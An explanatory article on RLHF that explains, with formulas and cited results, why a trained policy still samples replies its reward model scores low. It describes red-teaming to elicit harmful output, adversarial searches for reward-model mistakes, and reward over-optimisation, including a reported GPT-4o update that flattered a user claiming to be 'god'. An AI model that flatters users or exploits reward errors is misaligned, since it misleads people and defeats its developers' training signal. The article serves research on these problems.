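# Reward-model scores and sampled outputs: why a trained language model still writes text its reward model ranks low

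## Reward models, policies and how text is sampled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write replies that people prefer. It uses two neural networks, a reward model and a policy. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two replies, and it gives any reply to a prompt a single score, higher for preferred replies. The policy is the language model that users talk to, and training adjusts it so that its replies get higher scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of preparing chatbots for release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists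 GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

A policy trained with RLHF sometimes writes text that its reward model ranks near the bottom. Under heavy training, a policy sometimes has the opposite problem and writes bad text that the reward model ranks near the top.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, gives an example of a low-ranked reply. The researchers asked several variants of the model, tuned with different amounts of safety data, for "hilariously spicy roasts" to use at a comedy roast. A variant tuned on 1% of the safety data insulted the target's intelligence and mother, and the safety reward model scored that reply at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variants tuned on half and all of the data declined, and their refusals scored 0.94 and 0.93.

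Models can write text their reward model ranks low even when developers have trained them to maximise its scores. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the scores of a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model). They then had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful text out of it and several other models. The training reduced harmful output on average, but the lower tail of the score distribution still contained replies that the preference model rated as harmful. Ordinary users would see fewer of these replies, because the crowdworkers were deliberately seeking them and chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn.

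### Two separate networks

Meta's researchers built their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model (the policy) and changed only the last layer, replacing the one that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) with one that outputs a single number. Both models therefore started with the same knowledge. The researchers wanted this because a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might give high scores to invented facts.

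In use the two have little in common. A reward model takes in a prompt and a finished reply and returns a score for the whole. A policy takes in the prompt and whatever text exists so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The decoding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the policy again, until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

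$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The product does not include the reward model's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a harmful request the policy puts 97% of its probability on openings that lead into a refusal and 3% on the word "Sure". Sampling then picks "Sure" 3% of the time, and the policy computes the next token for a reply that begins that way, which will usually go on to comply. Sampling does not compare the partial reply with a possible refusal at any step.

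The reward model does not run in ordinary deployment, and any effect it had is already in the policy's weights. A developer can instead use it to score several replies to each prompt and return the highest-scoring one, a procedure known as best-of-n, but this takes more compute for every answer. Ganguli and colleagues note that RLHF takes a lot of compute during training and little afterwards, while the reverse is true of ranking samples.

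### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a pretrained language model and usually fine-tune it first on example answers. Meta's team noticed that samples from the tuned model were often as good as the handwritten answers, and stopped after 27,540 examples. The resulting model commonly serves as the reference model, the starting point for the later stages.

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two replies from different variants of the model, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety.

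A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such comparisons into scores. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust its weights $\theta$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising the loss

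$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. When the chosen reply is ahead by 2 the loss is 0.13, and when it is behind by 2 the loss is 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order do most of the work of changing the weights. Meta's version also subtracts a margin inside the brackets, larger for pairs that annotators marked as far apart, which pushes the scores of such pairs further from each other.

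The loss depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change the loss, so scores have no natural zero, and a score is "low" only relative to those of other replies to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that one number can sum up what people think of a reply. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject says that people's preferences don't fit this assumption, because they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and involve several dimensions. The roast jokes show the last problem. The reply that scored 0.05 for safety scored 0.65 on Meta's other reward model, the one for helpfulness, where the two refusals scored only 0.41 and 0.38. The two models therefore ranked the replies in opposite orders. Meta's team had trained two models because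 it expected such conflicts.

Policy training needs a single number, so Meta used the safety score if the prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The reply with a safety score of 0.05 therefore counts as 0.05. Another set of roast jokes, from the variant tuned on 10% of the safety data, had a safety score of 0.18, which is above the threshold, so on an untagged prompt it would count as 0.66. A missing tag or a small difference in the safety score can thus change whether the training signal treats a reply as bad.

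### Training the policy

With a score in hand, developers train the policy to raise it without letting the policy wander too far from where it began. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt $x$ comes from a training set $D$, the policy $\pi$ writes the reply $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second term is a penalty for distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, weighted by the KL coefficient $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

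The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If every reply the policy writes is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At 10 nats, the typical ratio between the two probabilities is about 22,000. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how practitioners estimate the divergence by sampling replies from the policy, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each model, and subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's. Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty falls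 on text that the policy writes but the reference model seldom would.

In each round of training, the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make replies with better-than-expected scores more probable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies the score once, at the end of each reply. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds with 512 replies in each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 replies in total.

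The first term of the objective is an average, so a rare low-scoring reply barely changes it. If the policy writes a reply once in 10,000 draws and that reply scores 10 points below the rest, it lowers the average by a thousandth of a point. Bai and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily than the plain score does, to improve the worst outputs, but they did not try it.

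The penalty's effect varies a good deal in practice. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting point, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of score. A gap of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%, and they suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones, but on rescaled scores, so these values are not comparable with Bai and colleagues'. In the first application of RLHF to language models, in 2019, a controller raised $\beta$ when the divergence overshot a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short.

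By 2026 many developers had dropped the penalty for models that reason at length or use tools. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. Much of that training takes its reward from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which leaves less room for a policy to exploit errors in the reward. Developers still use learned reward models where no such check exists. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) computes the reward on harmless prompts by averaging a score from the learned reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and a grade from GPT-5-mini for how far the reply refuses.

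### Good and bad replies, high and low scores

A good reply can score low and a bad one high, as in one test pair from Bai and colleagues. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation but gets some figures wrong, including the total number of electors, which it gives as 270 (the total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The preference models strongly favoured the fluent reply, possibly in part because people wrote both replies and the models had trained only on text from language models.

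| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reply** | The intended result. Training makes the reply more common. Example: a refusal to write a scam email. | The reward model is wrong, and training makes a good reply rarer. Example: the honest "I don't know" about the election. |
| **Bad reply** | The reward model is wrong, and training or selection encourages the reply. Example: the fluent, inaccurate election answer. | The reward model is right, and the policy writes the reply anyway. Example: the roast insults, by the standard of the safety reward model. |

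The two cells in the bottom row are the two failures. In their survey, Casper and colleagues make much the same distinction between problems with the reward model and problems with the policy. The policy problems include cases where a policy behaves badly in deployment even though every reward it received in training was correct. A bad reply with a low score is a policy problem, whereas a bad reply with a high score starts with an error in the reward model, and optimisation then makes such replies common.

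Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this second failure from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the policy learns to earn higher scores even on new prompts, but the score doesn't quite measure the right thing. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the chatbot warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". He thinks preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour. That would put the reply in the bottom-left cell, though his account includes no reward-model score for it.

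A developer can tell which failure has occurred by comparing the reward model's scores for the bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt. The remedy depends on the result. If the bad reply scores lower, the reward model already ranks the two correctly, and the developer can make more use of it. After Meta's team added adversarial prompts to its RLHF stage, fewer replies had safety scores near zero, while helpfulness scores held steady. Ganguli and colleagues had a preference model rank 16 samples and kept only the least harmful. Models that used this method were the hardest to attack at every size they tested, although their replies tended to be evasive.

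If the reward model scores the bad reply higher, further training makes such replies more common, and ranking samples selects them. The developer has to correct the reward model, for example with new comparisons that include this kind of text, or limit how strongly training optimises the policy against it. Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text unlike its training data.

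The two remedies conflict over how much to limit optimisation. A larger $\beta$, or an earlier end to training, gives the policy less room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the policy still writes more of the low-scored text that the reference model was liable to write.

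## What it means for a reward model to rank a reply low

People use "low" in three ways when they talk about reward-model scores. A reply may score below another reply to the same prompt. It may sit in the bottom share, say the lowest 1%, of the replies that the policy itself writes to that prompt. Or it may fall below a fixed number that a developer has chosen, such as the safety score of 0.15 at which Meta's training switched from one reward model to the other. A reply can be low in one of these ways and not in the others, as these invented scores show:

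| Prompt | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How do I file a late tax return? | Complete and correct | 4.1 |
| | Correct, but omits a form | 3.8 |
| | Gives the wrong deadline | 1.0 |
| Write a threatening letter to my neighbour | Declines, offers to help with a complaint | −0.5 |
| | Writes a veiled threat | −2.2 |
| | Writes an open threat | −4.0 |

A filter with a threshold of 0 would let through the worst reply in the tax group, which gives the wrong deadline, and block the polite refusal, which is the best reply in its group. Few people would call the tax answer that omits a form a bad reply, even though it scores below the complete one.

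Whether a reply ranks low depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Every policy has a lowest-scoring 1%, however good it is. A reply that ranked in the middle of the samples before training may rank near the bottom afterwards with the same score, because the other samples now score higher.

### Scores from different prompts

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Written $c(x)$, it cancels in every comparison:

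$$\big(r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

A reward model that scored every answer to a tax question 3 points higher would fit the annotators' choices equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every reply to a prompt $x$ doesn't change the ideal result of policy training either, since it shifts the average score by the same amount whatever the policy writes.

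When people compare items from a fixed list, a single convention removes the ambiguity. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. But reward-model comparisons normally pair two replies to the same prompt, so nothing links the scores for one prompt to those for another, and a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the comparisons.

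In practice the constants are not arbitrary, because one network computes all the scores. Bai and colleagues ran their preference models on outside conversations in which people had marked each AI reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies scored significantly lower than the others, even though they came from different conversations. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since hostile messages probably draw more harmful replies. Comparing scores across prompts can therefore be informative, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it.

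This matters most when a threshold is applied to the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities before using them to block unsafe text. Another option is to collect comparisons between replies to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical objection to this, and calculates that such pairs tend to have larger score differences, which makes them easier to label consistently. However, annotators would have to make odd comparisons, such as whether a good answer to a tax question is better than a good refusal.

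### Small margins

A reward model can put two replies in the right order and still be of little use for training. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the size of the gap:

$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}$$

If 55% of annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the fitted gap between the two scores is 0.2. If 95% do, it is 2.9. The gap measures how much annotators agree, not how much worse one reply is. A reply that nearly everyone finds slightly clumsy can score 3 points lower than the alternative, while a dangerous reply that fools half the annotators scores the same as the alternative. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but they only used this to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

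To see what a small gap does to training, take a policy that writes only two replies to a prompt, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$. Its average score is $J=p\,r_g+(1-p)\,r_b$. Language models compute probabilities from an adjustable number $z$, here with $p=\sigma(z)$, and the slope of the average score with respect to that number is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(r_g-r_b)$$

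When both replies are equally likely, a score gap of 2 gives a slope of 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.025. The push towards the higher-scoring reply is therefore 20 times weaker with the smaller gap, while the KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference model as strongly as before.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a general version of this. If a reward model gives the policy's samples nearly equal scores, both the reward model's score and the true quality of the replies rise slowly under policy-gradient methods such as PPO. A reward model can rank replies correctly and still score them nearly equally, so a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. The same reward model may also give widely spread scores to one policy's replies and nearly equal scores to another's.

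### Whether harmful text really scores low

The idea that policies write text their reward models rank low assumes that reward models rank bad text low. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score, with a separate constant for each prompt to absorb its effects.

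With other features equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, about a seventh of the model's range of −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version, trained without Anthropic's comparisons, scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Training on those comparisons evidently led the model to score harmless text higher.

The model's scores were less reliable on individual pairs. On 26% of them, it scored the text the annotator rejected above the one the annotator chose. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the annotator, but further training reversed the order.

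The 26% figure doesn't measure how often harmful texts score high. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell them apart either. The reward model usually gave the two similar scores, so a small change could flip their order. Some human labels also look doubtful. Where GPT-4 Turbo did find a difference, it agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did too, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed with the annotator. This doesn't prove the annotators wrong, since GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias. But Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers supplied the comparisons, found that Anthropic researchers agreed with those crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

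The OpenAssistant model is also small, with 435 million parameters. Bai and colleagues' largest had 52 billion, and it too had trouble comparing replies of similar quality. One of their later preference models picked the preferred reply in 74% of test pairs from their earliest chat models, but in only 67% of pairs from their RLHF-trained models, whose replies were generally better. Reward models seem to distinguish bad replies from good ones more easily than good replies from slightly better ones.

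### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Harmful text can also score high because a reward model has learned to value something else. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse. A model that knew nothing about harm would get about half of those pairs right. Doing much worse means that it tends to prefer the harmful reply, presumably because that reply does what the user asked. (Policies trained on helpfulness alone were also far easier to provoke into harmful output.)

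Preference models trained on both kinds of data did learn to rank helpful answers and polite refusals sensibly, and larger ones were less sensitive to the mix. They still had to put two qualities into one number. Suppose that number is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on helpfulness $h$ and $1-w$ on safety $s$. A harmful answer then outranks a refusal whenever

$$w\,(h_{\text{answer}}-h_{\text{refusal}})>(1-w)\,(s_{\text{refusal}}-s_{\text{answer}})$$

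Meta's roast jokes scored about 0.25 higher than the refusals on helpfulness and almost 0.9 lower on safety. Helpfulness would need nearly four fifths of the weight for the jokes to rank above the refusals. A detailed technical answer whose danger is less obvious might score 0.6 higher than a refusal on helpfulness and only 0.4 lower on safety, so it would rank higher with equal weights. When a single network scores both qualities together, the weights on helpfulness and safety are not visible and depend on the training data. Bai and colleagues' main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

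Developers were still adjusting this balance by hand in 2026. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that handle both images and text, using a reward that adds points for safety and helpfulness and subtracts them for needless refusals. When the weights on safety and needless refusals were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses different reward models for harmful and harmless prompts instead of summing separate terms. On harmless prompts, a full refusal earns 0 and a fully helpful answer earns 1. The method relies on knowing which prompts are harmful, much as Meta's relied on risk tags.

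### Searching for mistakes

Ordinary test pairs reveal only the mistakes a reward model makes on those pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, searched for mistakes directly with a method called REFORM. They looked for good replies that score below a known bad reply to the same prompt, and bad replies that score above a known good one.

The search for underrated good replies started with a policy that usually writes good text. At each step, the search took the policy's most probable next tokens and chose the one that gave the unfinished reply the lowest reward-model score, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. The search for overrated bad replies used a policy trained on reversed preferences and chose tokens that raised the score. Gemini checked that the good replies were still good and the bad ones still bad. Simpler methods, such as random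 edits, also found overrated bad replies but mostly failed to find underrated good ones.

They then applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, added the mistakes it found to the training data with the replies correctly ranked, and retrained. The new reward models handled padded, repeated, capitalised or misspelled harmful text better, and were as accurate as before on ordinary test pairs. A search like this shows that a reward model makes mistakes on text close to normal text, but not how often a policy would write such text unprompted.

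Benchmarks give a broader but shallower check. In the safety part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores one reply that declines and three that comply for each of 450 prompts. It succeeds only if it scores the refusal highest, which would happen 25% of the time with random scores. The 21 leading models succeeded 88.1% to 96.9% of the time. The same models succeeded only 35.0% to 66.3% of the time on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

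Reward models rank harmful compliance low in most clear cases. But the safety test has a gap, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. Averages can also hide weak areas. On the original *RewardBench* (2024), a model built on Mistral 7B was right on 86.7% of safety comparisons overall but only 61.8% of those from the Do Not Answer set, where guessing would give 50%.

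By March 2026 the leading models were close to the maximum on that original benchmark, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and rates the benchmark as not yet saturated. Newer benchmarks, such as *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), mostly cover other kinds of text.

High accuracy on fixed wording may also not hold when the wording changes. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs in the safety parts of two benchmarks and found a high risk of failure in nearly every reward model it examined. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether models ranked the same four replies, written in different styles, in the same order for three phrasings of a request. Among models that give a single numerical score, the most accurate did so only 57.95% of the time. Random orderings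 would match about 0.2% of the time, so the scores were far from random, but the order still changed with the wording in about two in five tests. The replies differed mainly in style, which probably kept their scores close. Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts in the safety part and removed refusals, so their result does not show how stable rankings of harmful text are.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy does not predict training results well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even though both came from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results also fell when the reward model had trained on prompts unlike the policy's.

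### Diagnosing one bad output

A developer who finds a bad output can work out what failed in four steps.

1. Confirm that the output is bad without using the reward model. This is harder than it sounds. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about needless refusals (a correlation of 0.990, where 1 is perfect) but much less about borderline harmful answers (0.356). Borderline cases need several judges, preferably including people.
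2. Draw about 100 more replies from the policy, with the same conversation, system prompt and decoding settings. If none is good, get a good one from another model or write one. Handwritten replies are riskier, because the reward model may have trained only on text from language models.
3. Score everything with the reward model that trained the policy. Note whether the bad output scores below the good replies, by how much, and what share of the samples score lower still.
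4. Reword the prompt a few times without changing its meaning, score the same replies again, and check that the order holds.

Suppose the good replies score between 2.6 and 4.2. A bad output that scores 1.0 suggests a problem with the policy, since the reward model ranks it clearly below the good replies. Counting only scores below 0 as low would have missed this output. A bad output that scores 3.9 suggests a problem with the reward model, which ranks it above many good replies. The reward model correctly ranks a bad output at 2.5 below the good replies, but the nearest one is only 0.1 higher. That gap is too small for training to do much with, so the reward model needs work in this case too. If nearly all the samples are bad, an output's rank among them means little, and only its score relative to a good reply is informative.

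*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to thousands of prompts, with a small Qwen3 model as the policy and an open Skywork reward model. When the policy wrote harmful text, the paper attributed the failure to the policy alone if the reward model scored harmful text low, and to both models if it scored harmful text high. It also recorded cases where only the reward model failed, by favouring harmful text that the policy didn't write, which nobody can find by starting from a bad output. The paper tested the reward model on a harmful reply written in advance, which may score differently from the policy's own, so a developer investigating one output should score that exact text.

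When the reward model and the policy have both failed, the order of repairs matters. Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model before using it to train the policy, because a faulty reward model would have kept rewarding the harmful text. With both repaired, the policy gave fully safe replies to 95% of prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 86% when they repaired only the policy, using somewhat less data. A second search found failures on 4.3% of test prompts, down from 63.5%. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, where people could reasonably disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

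## How much probability the training objective leaves on low-scored replies

Suppose a reward model scores every harmful reply to a prompt below every refusal. Even perfect training against that score would leave the policy some chance of writing a harmful reply, because below a certain probability, reducing that chance further would add more to the KL penalty than to the expected score. A short calculation gives that probability.

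### The best possible policy

The calculation treats the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each possible reply, and ignores whether any real network could produce that list. For one prompt, the training objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra term $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reply's probability is zero:

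$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each reply's reference probability is multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by the sum of these products over all replies, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. Only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt affect the result.

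The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every reply the reference model can write keeps some probability, however low its score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes this in a corollary. Language models give every token a probability above zero at every step, so in principle this covers every possible reply.

How much probability remains depends on the score gap and on β. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that refusals score 2 points higher than harmful answers. The odds of compliance start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and perfect training multiplies them by $e^{-2/\beta}$. With β = 1 the odds fall to 0.034, which means the policy complies 3.3% of the time. With β = 0.5 it complies 0.46% of the time. Smaller score gaps leave much more:

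| Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.46% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 8.4% | 0.17% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 17.0% | 8.4% |

Real harmful replies don't all get the same score. Suppose the reward model scores a twentieth of them too high, so that 1 of the 20 percentage points scores the same as a refusal and the other 19 score 2 points lower. With β = 0.5, the best policy now complies 1.7% of the time instead of 0.46%, and about three quarters of the remaining harmful replies are the misscored ones. However small β gets, compliance never falls below 1.2%, because lowering β removes only the harmful replies with low scores.

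The coefficients that developers have reported for RLHF are much smaller than those in the table. At Bai and colleagues' value of 0.001, even a gap of 0.1 points would cut the odds of the worse reply by a factor of $e^{100}$. If a policy trained with such a coefficient still writes text that scores clearly lower than the alternatives, the cause is incomplete training rather than the penalty. Training tends to stop short of the optimum on replies it seldom samples.

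A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains toy bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward for valid output. With β = 0.02, the formula leaves almost no invalid output, but the trained models still produced it about 0.4% of the time, averaged across eight starting models, and the variety of their output fell sharply.

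### The optimum as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference model gives the prior, exp(score/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In the example above, the prior odds favour a refusal by 4 to 1. A score gap of 2 at β = 1 multiplies those odds by about 7.4, giving posterior odds of about 30 to 1. With a smaller β, the same gap counts as stronger evidence.

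If the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the tilted policy is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. If a text has a 5% chance of being inoffensive, its probability relative to that of a certainly inoffensive text falls to a twentieth of what it was under the reference model.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the objective includes the penalty. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or share it among replies tied for first. That would remove every low-scored reply, but also nearly all the variety in the policy's writing. The penalty preserves variety but also leaves some probability on low-scored replies.

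Developers who want to rule out some kinds of text completely need a different target. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest multiplying the reference probability by 0 for any text that contains a swear word and by 1 for everything else. A filter that discards unacceptable samples and draws again can produce this target, but ordinary reward-model training can't, because it would need a score of minus infinity for text that contains a swear word.

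The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of error, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. A proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows how much the second kind costs. The training objective for any policy $\pi$ equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the second term alone determines how far a policy falls short of the optimum. In the example with β = 0.5, a policy that complies 3.3% of the time instead of the ideal 0.46% scores only about 0.02 points lower on the objective.

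### The odds between two replies

The formula also applies to single pairs of replies. Dividing one reply's probability by another's removes $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the score gap into the share of raters, $\alpha$, who prefer the first reply. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the result as their Theorem 3.1:

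$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. If 90% of raters prefer $y_c$ and β = 0.1, the last factor is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which is a shift of 22 nats on a logarithmic scale.

A shift of 22 nats is small next to the differences between whole replies. If each token has a probability of about 37%, it lowers the reply's log-probability by 1 nat, so a reply that is 23 tokens longer starts 23 nats lower. In one pair from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a user who has asked about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The small open model Pythia 2.8B gave the rejected reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher.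 With 90% agreement among raters, even perfect training would reverse that order only if β were below 0.005.

The theorem holds for RLHF and also for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO turns the tilting formula around to express the score through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

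It then puts this expression into the reward model's training loss. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO compares the ratios of each reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, not the policy's probabilities themselves. The loss therefore falls when the preferred reply's ratio rises relative to the rejected reply's, even if the policy still gives the rejected reply a higher probability.

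### How trained models rank preference pairs

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on the common datasets. Llama 2 7B Chat, for instance, scored 46.2% on test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A synthetic dataset was the exception, with accuracies between 75% and 80%.

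They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would reach, using pairs that several people had rated in the Alpaca Farm dataset. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10.

| Model | Observed accuracy | Idealised accuracy: median (range) | Observed, adjusted for length | Idealised, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
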